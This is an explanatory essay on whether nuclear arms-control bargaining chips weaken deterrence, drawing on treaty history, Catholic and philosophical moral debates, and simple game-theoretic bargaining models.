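# Do Bargaining Chips in Arms Control Undermine Deterrence?

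## What are bargaining chips, and what does deterrence require?

In arms control, a bargaining chip is a capability that a state builds, keeps or threatens to build at least partly to trade it away for a concession. The practice is older than nuclear weapons. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the United States abandoned a huge warship programme begun during the First World War, and other naval powers accepted limits on their fleets in return. Hayes (1974) points out in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* that Congress was never likely to pay for that programme on its wartime scale.

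The United States and the Soviet Union brought the practice into their nuclear talks from 1969 onwards, and people have argued about it ever since. Defenders say a rival limits its forces only when it would otherwise face something worse. This is leverage, the power to get better terms because the other side would be worse off without an agreement. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, compares it to wage bargaining, where a union wins more from an employer when workers are scarce. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms-control official, wants Washington to return to the Cold War's dual-track approach of preparing to deploy a weapon while offering to limit or cancel it by agreement.

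Critics doubt that bargaining chips lead to treaties. A separate worry is that they may weaken deterrence. Governments say they buy nuclear forces to prevent attack, and a weapon may be less effective at this if its owner is openly willing to trade it away.

Four treaties come up repeatedly in the argument, and none is still in force. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020) sets out the terms of the three Cold War agreements, and the website PolicyRisk lists the caps in New START.

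| Treaty | What it limited | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles: two sites per side with up to 100 launchers each, cut to one site in 1974 | No. The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | No. The United States withdrew in 2019 |
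| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers per side | No. It expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side | No. It expired in February 2026 |

The warhead figures follow counting rules and do not give the true number of bombs. New START counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry up to 20 weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The 43 American bombers counted under the treaty in September 2022 therefore added 43 warheads to the total but could have carried up to 860.

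### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. During the Cold War, the United States tried to deter a Soviet nuclear strike by keeping the ability to destroy Soviet cities in response. A defender can also deter by denial, which means making an attack likely to fail, but large nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening retaliation. Both methods depend on what the attacker believes, so a change in belief can weaken deterrence even when the forces stay the same.

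Deterrence by punishment requires second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. The standard example is a missile submarine hidden at sea. Wolfe (2026), testifying to Congress about the US Navy's submarine missiles, described the new Columbia-class boats as part of the minimum force needed to deter an attack on the American homeland. In September 2022, submarines carried 981 of the 1,420 American warheads counted under New START, or about seven in ten, according to figures reproduced by the Congressional Research Service. The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to second-strike capability. A state with 1,000 warheads can retaliate with only 50 if an attacker destroys the other 950, while a state with 300 warheads, mostly at sea, may be able to retaliate with 200.

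Extended deterrence means deterring attacks on allies as well as on oneself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026), the United States has long aimed to protect more than 30 allies and partners in this way, possibly with nuclear weapons. This is harder than deterring an attack on one's own territory. Few attackers would doubt that a country will fight for its own cities, but an attacker may well doubt that the United States would risk Chicago to defend Hamburg or Seoul. The allies may doubt it too, so they watch what the United States deploys, what it offers to remove, and what it says. The 2026 National Defense Strategy, for example, did not explicitly mention extended deterrence.

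Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw in 1960 that the fear of a first strike could push a government into striking first. Missiles that carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target, are known as MIRVs. They make the problem worse when they sit in fixed silos, because one or two attacking warheads might destroy ten. The United States now puts a single warhead on each of its land-based missiles, so that an attacker has to use at least as many warheads as it destroys.

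Arms-race stability means that neither side's weapons drive the other to build more. Acton's main example is its absence in early 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had studied a first-strike plan the summer before. This was part of what led him to send missiles to Cuba. Acton treats the two kinds of stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears for its forces can launch them within minutes, disperse them within days or build more over several years. A bargaining chip can therefore do damage slowly, by prompting a rival to build, and also quickly, if it tempts someone to shoot first.

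### Four things that people call a chip

Hayes admits that "bargaining chip" is more a label than a concept, and people have attached it to four rather different things.

One kind of bargaining chip is a deployed weapon. The United States began placing Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe in 1983, and it destroyed 846 missiles under the INF Treaty. A deployed weapon is already part of the deterrent, so trading it away removes something an adversary has had to reckon with. This kind of chip also includes old weapons. Hayes complains that governments make impassioned cases for obsolete bombers and troop deployments to have something to trade.

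A programme under construction can deter only through the prospect of its completion. Safeguard, the American missile-defence system of the early 1970s, was still under construction when the Nixon administration told Congress that its negotiators needed it as a bargaining chip. The owner of such a programme is trading away a future capability. What it can get in return depends on whether the rival expects the system to work and the legislature to keep funding it.

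The owner may also hold an option it has not yet exercised. American land-based missiles once carried three warheads each, and since New START lapsed some experts have debated loading extra warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Cooper recommends a wider set of preparations that the United States would use only if Russia or China raced ahead. Such options are easy to keep but awkward to surrender. A missile with room for two more warheads still has that room after its owner promises not to fill it, so the other side may want inspections before it offers anything in return.

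Last, a state can impose a restriction on a rival and offer to lift it. Economic sanctions work like this, and so could the American controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. The state keeps all of its own forces, but lifting the restriction shifts the balance by making the rival stronger. This is also hard to undo, because reimposing an export control doesn't bring back hardware the rival has already received.

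AI hardware matters because developers use it to train models. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand processors, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. Some proposals for controlling the most capable AI systems would cap this total, much as START capped warheads.

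### Proof of commitment, or expendable?

Some analysts say that the Safeguard programme persuaded the Soviet Union to negotiate because it showed how committed the United States was to missile defence. Others say that it worked because the United States could trade it away. Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist who worked for the Congressional Research Service, observes that Safeguard could not have been both a firm commitment and a bargaining chip. The United States should not have been willing to give up Safeguard if it needed the programme, but the Soviet Union had less reason to make concessions for a programme the United States did not need.

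American negotiators had seen the same difficulty. In *The bargaining chip theory*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in 1982, a veteran of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks called the "bargaining chip" label the surest sign that a weapon was in trouble. The article cites two former chief negotiators, Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, who argued that a weapon needed for security can be justified on its own merits. On this view, officials use the bargaining chip argument when the military argument has failed.

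That claim goes a little too far. A state can find a weapon useful and still value it less than the concession on offer. A rival may also make concessions to get rid of a weapon that would leave it worse off, whatever the owner privately thinks of the weapon. And a state can commit to an aim rather than to a particular weapon. In Cooper's version of the dual-track approach, the United States has to convince its rivals that it will not let them gain a lasting advantage, but it can be flexible about which missile it uses to prevent that.

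Even so, the two messages are hard to separate in practice. When NATO adopted its dual-track decision in 1979, it said that the United States needed to modernise its intermediate-range forces even if the Soviet Union agreed to limit its new SS-20 missiles. Eight years later, the United States agreed to give up every missile of that class. Anyone who had believed the 1979 statement had some reason to ask what had changed. One large change was that the Soviet Union was giving up its missiles too.

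### Held, offered, traded

Deterrence might suffer at three points in the life of a chip, and the cause is different at each.

While a state holds the chip, the danger comes from the weapon and from the other side's reaction to it. Hayes describes how this happens. The other side won't make concessions in return for a bluff, so the owner has to fund the programme, test the weapon and insist in public that it is indispensable. Contractors, officers and legislators come to depend on the programme, and some of them come to believe in it. The other side prepares chips of its own so that it does not have to trade a real capability for a dubious one. The result can be more weapons on both sides and less arms-race stability.

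A bargaining chip can also harm crisis stability. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting the MX, a new ten-warhead missile, into silos it knew to be vulnerable, partly because it thought the missile would be useful in negotiations. Such harm is an argument against using bargaining chips only if the state would otherwise have cancelled the weapon or based it more safely.

When a state offers a weapon as a bargaining chip, its forces stay the same and only beliefs can change. An adversary may conclude that the state never valued the weapon much, and an ally that relied on the weapon may conclude that its protection is negotiable. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) shows how seriously American governments took the risk of alarming allies. When Washington agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara privately told the West German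 chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that Western military strength had made the agreement possible and that both countries should keep expanding their forces. The military improvements that reassured allies often undermined the stability that the treaties were supposed to provide.

After a trade, deterrence depends on whether the remaining forces are enough. Giving up some forces can strengthen it. Cameron describes how one of the two agreements of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers on each side and the other, the ABM Treaty, ruled out nationwide defences, so that each country stayed open to a devastating second strike if it attacked. Both governments gave up a form of protection, and each became surer that its own retaliation would get through.

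*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims that governments bring to arms control talks: disarmament, stability and advantage. People who pursue stability or advantage often object that disarmament can dismantle the forces that deter. Those who pursue advantage think that a limit strengthens deterrence when it binds an aggressive state more tightly than a peaceful one, but the other party will not knowingly agree to such a limit.

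A trade's effect on deterrence also depends heavily on how quickly the owner could reverse it. When a treaty ends, both sides are free to expand their arsenals, as Albertson (2025) noted in *Life After New START* before that treaty expired. A state that has scrapped its missiles and closed the factory may need years to replace them. If it promised only to leave spare warhead places on its missiles empty, it can fill them much sooner, and so can its rival.

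## Are deterrent forces mainly a means to negotiate?

If a missile can be worth more as a bargaining chip than as a deployed weapon, the same may be true of a whole arsenal. Deterrent forces would then be worth having chiefly for what they can obtain in talks. Hardly anyone has defended this claim outright, but two groups have come close. Some officials and analysts have argued for new weapons on the grounds that they would be useful in bringing a rival to the table. Some Catholic leaders, concerned with when it is permissible to own nuclear weapons, have argued that a deterrent is tolerable only while it leads towards disarmament.

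### Negotiating from strength

On 16 May 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked a group of supporters at the White House to lobby Congress for the MX missile. In the transcript published by the Reagan Library (1983), he admits that it sounds silly "to build a missile in order to get rid of missiles". He explained that American restraint had given the Soviet Union little reason to negotiate. He said the United States had to modernise until Soviet leaders knew they would lose too much by launching a nuclear attack, and then both sides could reduce to equal, verifiable limits. Reagan badly wanted reductions and hoped they might one day bring the number of weapons to zero, but he put the deterrent first.

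Others in Reagan's administration put more emphasis on trading the MX. In November 1982, NZPA's *MX an N-bargaining chip?* reported that officials had described the missile as a bargaining chip, while Reagan said that a secure force would discourage threats and improve the prospects for reductions. The following June, the government's arms control director, Kenneth Adelman, said the administration would give up the MX only if the Soviet Union gave up its medium and heavy missiles, according to the Wyoming State Tribune's *Congress Is Told MX Won't Be Scrapped* (1983).

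The argument continued after the Cold War. Woolf quotes the historian John Maurer, who wrote in 2019 that a Congress wanting progress on arms control should "forget restraint and double down on superiority". She also quotes Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, who warned in 2020 that cutting nuclear modernisation during talks would give the initiative to Moscow or Beijing.

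Cooper makes the fullest recent case for building weapons to get rivals to negotiate. Since the early 2010s, he argues, American governments have mostly replaced old weapons like for like while asking Russia and China for talks, and both countries have kept building. He thinks this was predictable, because rivals settle for a stable balance only when the terms are roughly even and each believes it cannot gain superiority. He concludes that a state that wants a treaty must first show that it can keep up. But he does not treat negotiation as the main purpose of deterrent forces. His goal is stable deterrence among the three powers, and the new weapons are meant to preserve it if the talks fail.

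He supports this by showing how the two sides swapped positions during the Cold War. In 1967 the United States was well ahead in nuclear forces, the Soviet Union was catching up, and Washington believed that Moscow led in missile defence. President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing nuclear forces and giving up missile defences. Moscow refused, and suggested equal, lower numbers of nuclear forces with no limits on defences. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear forces and feared American progress on defences. Moscow then favoured a freeze with limits on defences, while Washington wanted equal, lower numbers without those limits.

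Relative strength shaped what each government asked for. But in both periods, the side building up its forces refused the freeze. A government that expects to be stronger in five years has a reason to wait, so a build-up can delay an agreement as well as encourage one.

### A step towards disarmament

The American bishops' conference had put forward the moral version of this argument by 1979, and the Pope endorsed a similar position in June 1982, during the UN General Assembly's special session on disarmament. In *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, John Paul II (1982) judged that deterrence based on a balance of forces might still be morally acceptable, "certainly not as an end in itself but as a step" towards disarmament. He called this a minimum that always carried a real danger of explosion, and urged negotiated reductions under international control. He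 also warned against exploiting armaments for political or other interests. This warning is in some tension with buying weapons as bargaining chips, though trading missiles for missiles is close to the balanced reduction he wanted.

The American bishops turned the Pope's judgement into a test for particular weapons. In May 1983 they adopted their pastoral letter by 238 votes to 9 (United States Catholic Conference, 1983). The letter, USCCB's *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". The bishops held that deterrence was legitimate only to prevent nuclear war, and that a force sufficient to deter was enough, which ruled out seeking superiority. They also wanted Americans to judge each proposed weapon by whether it made progressive disarmament more or less likely.

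Reagan could have accepted that last test, since he said that the MX would make disarmament more likely. The bishops expected weapons of its type to make disarmament less likely. They opposed adding missiles that were vulnerable to attack yet able to destroy hardened targets quickly, and they supported an immediate, verifiable halt to new nuclear weapons on both sides. The administration rejected such a freeze. Much of this disagreement was over the factual question of whether building a weapon leads to its removal.

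The bishops' acceptance could also end. In 1979, Cardinal John Krol spoke for the bishops' conference in support of SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* quotes his warning that if hope of successful negotiation disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possessing the weapons as well as using them. Some bishops already rejected the compromise in 1983. They pointed out that deterrence had not led to substantial disarmament, and they feared that governments would use the Church's conditional approval to justify building more weapons.

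### Keeping weapons one has resolved never to use

Philosophers asked whether a state could morally hold a deterrent on these terms. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny (1985) argued that no nuclear attack large enough to deter the Soviet Union could be morally justified. He saw nothing illogical, however, in a government keeping its weapons while resolving never to fire them, because once an adversary attacks, the deterrent has failed and retaliation cannot change that.

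A government that has privately resolved not to retaliate must keep its adversary unsure of this. If it announces the resolve, its weapons may no longer deter, and if it conceals the resolve, it is practising deception. A government that sincerely threatens retaliation intends to do something it considers wrong. Kenny thought this argument reached its conclusion a little too quickly. His main objection, which Lackey (1986) quotes at length in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, was that everyone in the chain of command must be willing to kill millions of non-combatants. A leader's private resolve not to retaliate doesn't remove that requirement for subordinates.

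Kenny wanted the West to cancel its new nuclear systems and scrap American land-based and airborne strategic weapons, while keeping some submarines whose missiles it would never fire. Such a force could still give the West leverage in disarmament talks, which brings Kenny closer to the strong claim than Reagan or Cooper. But the submarines would provide leverage only if Soviet leaders thought that someone might fire the missiles, so the West would have to maintain at least an implied threat to use them.

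Boyle, Finnis and Grisez (1988), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, rejected three defences of deterrence: that it is a bluff, that it is the lesser evil, and the bishops' view that it is a step towards disarmament. As Jordan Bishop (1988) explains in *The Crime of Deterrence*, they believed that some acts are wrong whatever good they achieve. In their view, a plan to trade the weapons away in ten years does not excuse a state's intention to kill innocent people today. They therefore favoured giving up the deterrent unilaterally. According to Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, the bishops' drafting committee had decided at the start of its work not to support that course.

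Lackey, who was no admirer of nuclear deterrence, thought that Kenny had neglected probabilities. He imagined a state that could cut its risk of nuclear attack from 90% to 10%, but only by building a machine certain to retaliate. If about as many people would die in a war with the machine as without it, building it cuts the expected deaths to about a ninth. Many people would think it permissible to build the machine. For anyone persuaded by this example, preventing an attack is enough to justify the deterrent, even if it never leads to a treaty.

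Treaties matter more over longer periods because the risk that deterrence will fail accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance of at least one failure is then about 10% over ten years and about 39% over fifty. This risk is the best reason for the bishops' refusal to treat deterrence as a permanent basis for peace. It justifies looking for a safe way to stop relying on deterrence, but it does not make the weapons less necessary in the meantime.

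### Fear and time

A more basic problem with the strong claim is that a chip is valuable in talks only if the other side has something to fear from it. If two states kept weapons purely to trade them away, and each knew this about the other, neither would have much reason to make concessions, because neither would expect to suffer if the other kept its weapons. A rival may fear an attack, the loss of its own retaliatory force, or the cost of keeping up. Even the cost matters only if the rival believes the weapon is dangerous enough to need an answer. Bargaining value therefore depends on military value, at least as the rival sees it, and cannot replace it.

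Deterrence also has to work every day, while negotiations seldom produce an agreement. START took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991, and the Soviet Union refused to attend for more than a year. New START expired without a successor. A force kept mainly to be traded would have served little purpose for most of that time, but the states that owned these forces still wanted protection, particularly when relations were bad and talks had stopped.

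The same record is a problem for the moral version, because the bishops did not say how long negotiations could stall before their acceptance of deterrence lapsed. If it lapsed whenever talks broke down, governments would have to disarm when they felt most threatened, but the requirement to negotiate would mean very little if it never lapsed.

### Do weapons bring treaties?

Woolf argues that people who believe in negotiating from strength reason backwards from a successful treaty. They find military spending from some years before and conclude that it made the treaty possible. Nobody can test that conclusion, because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without the spending. A weaker state can also respond to a build-up without negotiating, and the Soviet Union expanded some forces even while it agreed to limit others. Soviet leaders had other reasons to want arms limits, including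 their budget and their limited technology.

Woolf also finds the timing unconvincing. American defence spending rose from $317 billion in 1981 to $426 billion in 1986, but START made no progress while budgets were rising. This objection is weaker than it looks, because new weapons take years to build and a rival may wait to see whether they arrive. Her better example is START II, where strength won an agreement but did not secure a lasting limit. A badly weakened Russia signed the treaty in 1993 on terms that suited Washington, then withdrew in 2002, before it had ever taken effect, and went on to modernise its forces.

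Cooper replies that Woolf gives too much credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming Soviet leader. Moscow agreed to resume talks in January 1985, before Gorbachev took power, and he had nothing to do with the ABM Treaty of 1972. Cooper says the cost of the arms race may have helped Gorbachev rise to power, but acknowledges that some historians doubt it damaged the Soviet economy that much. He also thinks spending totals are a poor measure of how much a particular missile frightened Soviet leaders. Reagan likewise said in March 1985 that the Soviets had returned to talks because his administration had pressed ahead with modernisation, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

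The January date counts against Woolf only on why the Soviet Union returned to negotiations, because the sweeping concessions came later, under Gorbachev. Cooper accepts that leverage is never the only influence and calls his own evidence circumstantial, which seems right. His evidence makes leverage a plausible cause of some agreements but does not show how much it contributed.

People who favour restraint can make the same mistake. The bishops noted that President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear testing in 1963 and that Khrushchev proposed a limited test ban the next month, and took this as evidence that one side's restraint can encourage the other's. Cameron recounts that McNamara credited the same test ban to Western military strength. We cannot tell from the order of events whether the bishops or McNamara was right.

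### If arms control is the mistake

Some analysts reject the goal of a treaty. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the international order while Russia and China want to overturn it, so they have no common idea of stability to write into an agreement. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when states need it least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France but does not need them. He says that hoping for a deal with Russia or China encourages the United States to delay modernising its forces, which weakens deterrence, including the protection of allies. He would keep talking to both governments without negotiating.

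This goes too far as a general rule. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed about 2,600 missiles between them while they were still rivals. Two governments can want different world orders and still both want to get rid of a particular weapon. Russia later violated the treaty, as Trachtenberg would point out. His scepticism is more damaging to the strong claim that deterrent forces are mainly a means to negotiate. If rivals will not trade, forces kept mainly for trading have lost their purpose, yet Trachtenberg wants those forces modernised because he values them for deterring attack.

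### The version that survives

The claim that weapons are mainly a means to negotiate is easier to defend for individual weapons than for a whole deterrent force. Kenny observed that one British missile submarine could inflict more damage than any Soviet government was likely to tolerate. Once a state has enough forces that can survive an attack, another missile may add little to the protection of its own territory, although the state may need more forces to reassure its allies. It can then reasonably value that missile mainly for what a rival would give up to have it removed. But the rival may refuse, or take nine years to agree, so the state must also be able to afford the missile and keep it safely without a deal.

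## Why would a weapon its owner may give up win concessions?

How much a government will concede to get rid of a rival's missile depends on how bad it expects things to be if the missile stays, and on what else it could do about the missile. A simple bargaining model shows how a bargaining chip can win concessions worth more than the chip costs, and how easily that gain disappears.

### A worked example

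Two states, A and B, are negotiating an arms control agreement worth a combined 100 points to them. The points stand for anything they care about, such as safety, influence or money saved. Each state's disagreement payoff is what it expects to get if the negotiations fail. A's is 20 and B's is 40, perhaps because B is richer and could better afford an arms race.

Without an agreement, the two states have 60 points between them, so the agreement creates a surplus of 40. If they split the surplus equally, A gets 20 + 20 = 40 and B gets 40 + 20 = 60. B gets more because it would have more without an agreement.

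Now A spends 6 points on a weapon that would endanger B, and B's disagreement payoff falls from 40 to 20. The surplus grows to 60, and each state gets 20 + 30 = 50. A gains 10 points in the negotiation, or 4 after subtracting the 6 it spent. A gives up the weapon under the agreement and never uses it, so the weapon helped A only by making failure to agree worse for B.

With an equal split, the general rule is:

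A's share = 50 + (A's disagreement payoff − B's disagreement payoff) ÷ 2

A therefore gains half a point for every point by which the weapon would hurt B, so a weapon that costs 6 has to cut B's payoff by more than 12 to be worth buying. A could get the same result by raising its own disagreement payoff by 20, for example by making its missiles harder to destroy, which would also leave A safer if the talks collapsed. The weapon in the example does nothing for A without a deal, so A gains 4 if the talks succeed and loses 6 if they fail. It is worth buying on average only if the chance of an agreement is above 60%.

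The equal split is an assumption. Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), starts from the whole range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no agreement. A could get anything from 20 to 60 before it buys the weapon, because B would refuse to take less than 40, and anything from 20 to 80 afterwards. The weapon makes B willing to accept worse terms, but A's negotiators still have to obtain them.

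### When the rival buys one too

B can respond with a weapon of its own. Suppose it also costs 6 and cuts A's disagreement payoff from 20 to 0. The surplus is now 80, and the split returns to 40 for A and 60 for B, but each state has spent 6 points. The table shows what each has left after paying for its weapon.

| Who buys a weapon | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 60 |
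| Only A | 44 | 50 |
| Only B | 30 | 64 |
| Both | 34 | 54 |

A and B are each 4 points better off buying their weapons, whatever the other does. So both buy, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Hayes thought the pressure was greatest when the two sides insisted on equal forces, as the United States did in the 1970s, because a state that starts level and trades a real programme for a bargaining chip ends up behind. He saw the Washington Naval Conference as a trade of one chip for another. Britain mostly scrapped ships that new technology had made obsolete. Japan accepted a fleet 60% as large as the American or British one, which was still well above what it had in 1922.

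Trading chips can still be worthwhile if it happens early enough. If A and B agree, before either has paid, not to buy the weapon, each saves 6 points. Hayes's remedy was for the United States to make small reductions publicly and challenge the Soviet Union to match them. In the example, B gains 4 points by arming while A holds back, so public pressure would have to outweigh that gain for B to hold back too.

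### Would the owner really deploy it?

So far B has been sure that A will deploy the weapon if the talks fail. If B is instead sure that A would cancel it, B's disagreement payoff stays at 40, the split stays at 40 and 60, and A gains nothing for the 6 points it spent. Partial doubt can also leave A worse off for buying the weapon. If B thinks there is an even chance of deployment, its expected disagreement payoff is 30, and A's share rises by only 5, less than the 6 it spent.

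B has no reason to believe a threat by A to build the weapon only if the talks fail. B can work out that A would then have 20 points if it dropped the idea and 14 if it went ahead. If B did believe the threat, the disagreement payoffs would be 14 for A, which would have to pay for the weapon, and 20 for B. A would get 47 from the talks without spending anything, more than the 44 it keeps after building first.

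The threat becomes believable if the weapon is useful to A in itself. Suppose it would add 8 points to A's security. Building it after talks break down would then leave A with 22 points instead of 20, so B should expect A to build it. A's share of an agreement rises to 51, even though A hasn't spent anything. A chip's bargaining value therefore depends on its military value.

Starting work on the weapon can also help A win concessions. Once A has spent 5 of the 6 points, it needs only 1 more to finish, so even a weapon that adds just 2 points of security is worth completing. A government that wants to trade a weapon away therefore has a reason to begin building it, but doing so also makes the weapon harder to cancel if no trade comes.

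A state with a poor weapon can try to deceive its rival. Schelling distinguished two ways of fooling someone in a negotiation. One is to lie about the facts. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of Soviet jets that flew in parades with fake missiles and the exaggerated prospects of Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The other is tactical and can work even when both sides know all the facts. A government might announce that it will never accept less than a certain concession, so that backing down would embarrass it. But if its rival does not give way, it must either back down and be embarrassed or lose a deal it would have liked.

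### Why the owner wants it

Whether B should believe A depends on why A wants the weapon. In a 1975 essay on evaluating arms control proposals, Schelling distinguished three cases. A state may want a weapon whether or not its rival has one, only if its rival has one, or only to trade it away.

A state that wants a weapon regardless of its bargaining value is in a strong position, because everyone expects it to build the weapon unless it gets something in return. But it may also be hard to satisfy, since it will not trade a weapon it values at 30 points for a concession worth 20.

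A state that wants a weapon only to match its rival's should be happy with a ban on both sides, but it can't win many other concessions, because the rival can prevent the weapon by not building its own. The two governments mainly need to be sure that neither is cheating, which is a reason for inspections, though these can carry security risks.

If a state wants a weapon only to trade it away, and its rival knows this, the rival can wait for the state to lose patience and cancel the weapon. The state therefore has to act as if it wanted the weapon anyway. Pretending to want it only to match the rival's would work if the rival already had one and might scrap it. Otherwise the rival would have no reason to make concessions, because a state that wanted only to match its rival should be content if neither side had the weapon.

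It is difficult for a democracy to pretend that it intends to keep a weapon it may trade away. To get the money, the government may need to tell its legislature that the weapon is a bargaining chip, and the rival can learn this from the newspapers. If the government keeps up the pretence at home too, legislators and officers may come to believe it, as Hayes warned, and block the trade.

The rival can also make the opposite mistake and take a weapon for a bargaining chip when the owner really wants it. It will then offer too little, and the owner will deploy a weapon that both sides might have preferred to trade. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 1985) lists misrepresentation among the sources of uncertainty that complicate arms races, along with poor intelligence and mistakes in interpreting it. Better intelligence would reduce some of this uncertainty, but satellite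 images of missile silos don't show why a government built them.

### Why a rising power refuses a freeze

Disagreement payoffs also change over time. Suppose A is weaker today, with 20 points to B's 40, but is building missiles that should reverse those figures in five years. An agreement today gives A 40 points, and an agreement in five years would give it 60. Freezing both sides' forces at present levels would suit B very well, but A would give up the 20 extra points it expects to gain by waiting.

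This explains the reversal Cooper describes, in which Washington favoured a freeze in 1967 and Moscow favoured one in the early 1980s. Each government favoured a freeze when it expected its position to worsen without one, so neither need have changed its mind about arms control in general.

The same reasoning accounts for their views on missile defence. In each period, one government wanted to freeze the forces in which it led and limit the defences in which it thought it was behind. These positions were consistent because it sought limits where it expected to lose ground.

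Cooper expects a state to bargain stubbornly if it thinks its strength will last, as he believes Russia does, or that its weakness is temporary, as he believes China does. A bargaining chip could change that state's forecast. If B starts a programme that will keep its lead for five years, A has nothing to gain by waiting and might as well settle for 40 now. This seems to me the most promising use of a chip, because B only has to convince A that waiting won't help. But this works only if A believes B will keep funding the programme, since A will still wait if it expects B's next government to cancel it.

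### Concessions that weaken the next bargain

In the original example, A ended up scrapping its weapon in return for an equal share. But once the weapon is gone, B's disagreement payoff rises back to 40. If B can reopen the agreement, it can ask for 60 again, and A no longer has the weapon that won it 50. B may have promised not to do this, but no court could enforce the promise.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem for territory. In each round, one state proposes a new division of land, and the other accepts or goes to war. Whoever holds more land after one round is more likely to win a war in the next. A state that gives up land therefore also loses some of its ability to resist the next demand.

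In the model, a state that grows weaker as it gives up land usually still makes concessions, but a little at a time. Suppose a war would do it damage equal to twice the value of holding all the land for one round, and that it values each round at 90% of the one before. If land had no effect on military strength, the state would give up 20% of the land at once to avoid a war. If its chance of winning equals its share of the land, it gives up only 2% in a round, so it takes ten rounds to lose the same 20%, and the losses continue until it has no land left.

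If a small change in territory has a large effect on who would win a war, the weaker state tends to keep conceding until it has lost nearly everything. If the effect is small, the two states move towards a rough balance and the concessions stop. Fearon mentions that many scholars think nuclear weapons have made defence easier among the major powers. If they are right, a state with plenty of missiles that could survive an attack can trade a few away without becoming much more vulnerable to the next demand.

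Bargaining breaks down in the model when a concession can't be divided into small pieces or when it causes a sudden jump in military strength. Fearon's example is high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever holds it a large advantage. If its enemy can't commit to seeking nothing more, a state may prefer to fight for such a place while it still can.

Weapons differ from territory in some ways. When arms control talks fail, both sides usually keep their weapons, and war is much less likely than in Fearon's model. A state can also rebuild a missile more easily than it can retake a mountain. But Fearon's reasoning suggests which weapons will be hard to trade. Two states can remove a thousand similar missiles in ten stages, and each can stop if the other cheats. A single radar that a whole defence system depends on is harder to trade, because its owner loses most of the system's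 value as soon as it closes the radar.

States can protect themselves by giving up similar weapons at the same time. In the example where both A and B bought weapons, scrapping both returns the disagreement payoffs to 20 and 40 and leaves the split at 40 and 60, so neither state has a new reason to reopen the agreement. If A is trading its weapon for money or for a promise about something else, it would be wise to collect what it is owed before scrapping the weapon, or to keep the means of building another.

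### Arming in the expectation of talks

Schelling complained in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1985–86 that it often looked as if it was "the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?*, Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He thought negotiators had become too interested in the number of weapons and too little interested in what kind they were. If negotiators mainly count weapons, even a militarily useless one has some value in a trade.

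Meirowitz and colleagues found another way talks could encourage arming, even if nobody builds weapons as bargaining chips. In their model, two states dispute a prize and each secretly decides whether to arm. Each then demands a share of the prize, and they fight if the demands total more than the whole. Armed states demand more, so the main risk of arming is that the other state has armed too.

Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth 100, war destroys 20 of it, arming costs 16, and an armed state beats an unarmed one nine times in ten. By the paper's formulas, each state arms with a probability of 60%. War breaks out only if both have armed, which happens 36% of the time.

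Now suppose that the two states can meet before making their demands, and that these talks settle one in ten of the disputes between armed states. Arming is now less risky, so states do it more often, until an armed state is as likely to end up in a war as it was before. Each state now arms with a probability of about 67%. The overall chance of war rises to 40%, because the additional disputes between armed states outnumber the ones that the talks settle.

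A mediator can avoid this. In the paper's version, each state privately reports its strength to a neutral mediator, who then proposes a settlement. The mediator needs no army, money or secret intelligence. They sometimes leave a strong state unsure whether its opponent is weak, which gets the strong state to accept less than it would otherwise demand. That reduces the reward for being strong, so fewer states arm than under direct talks.

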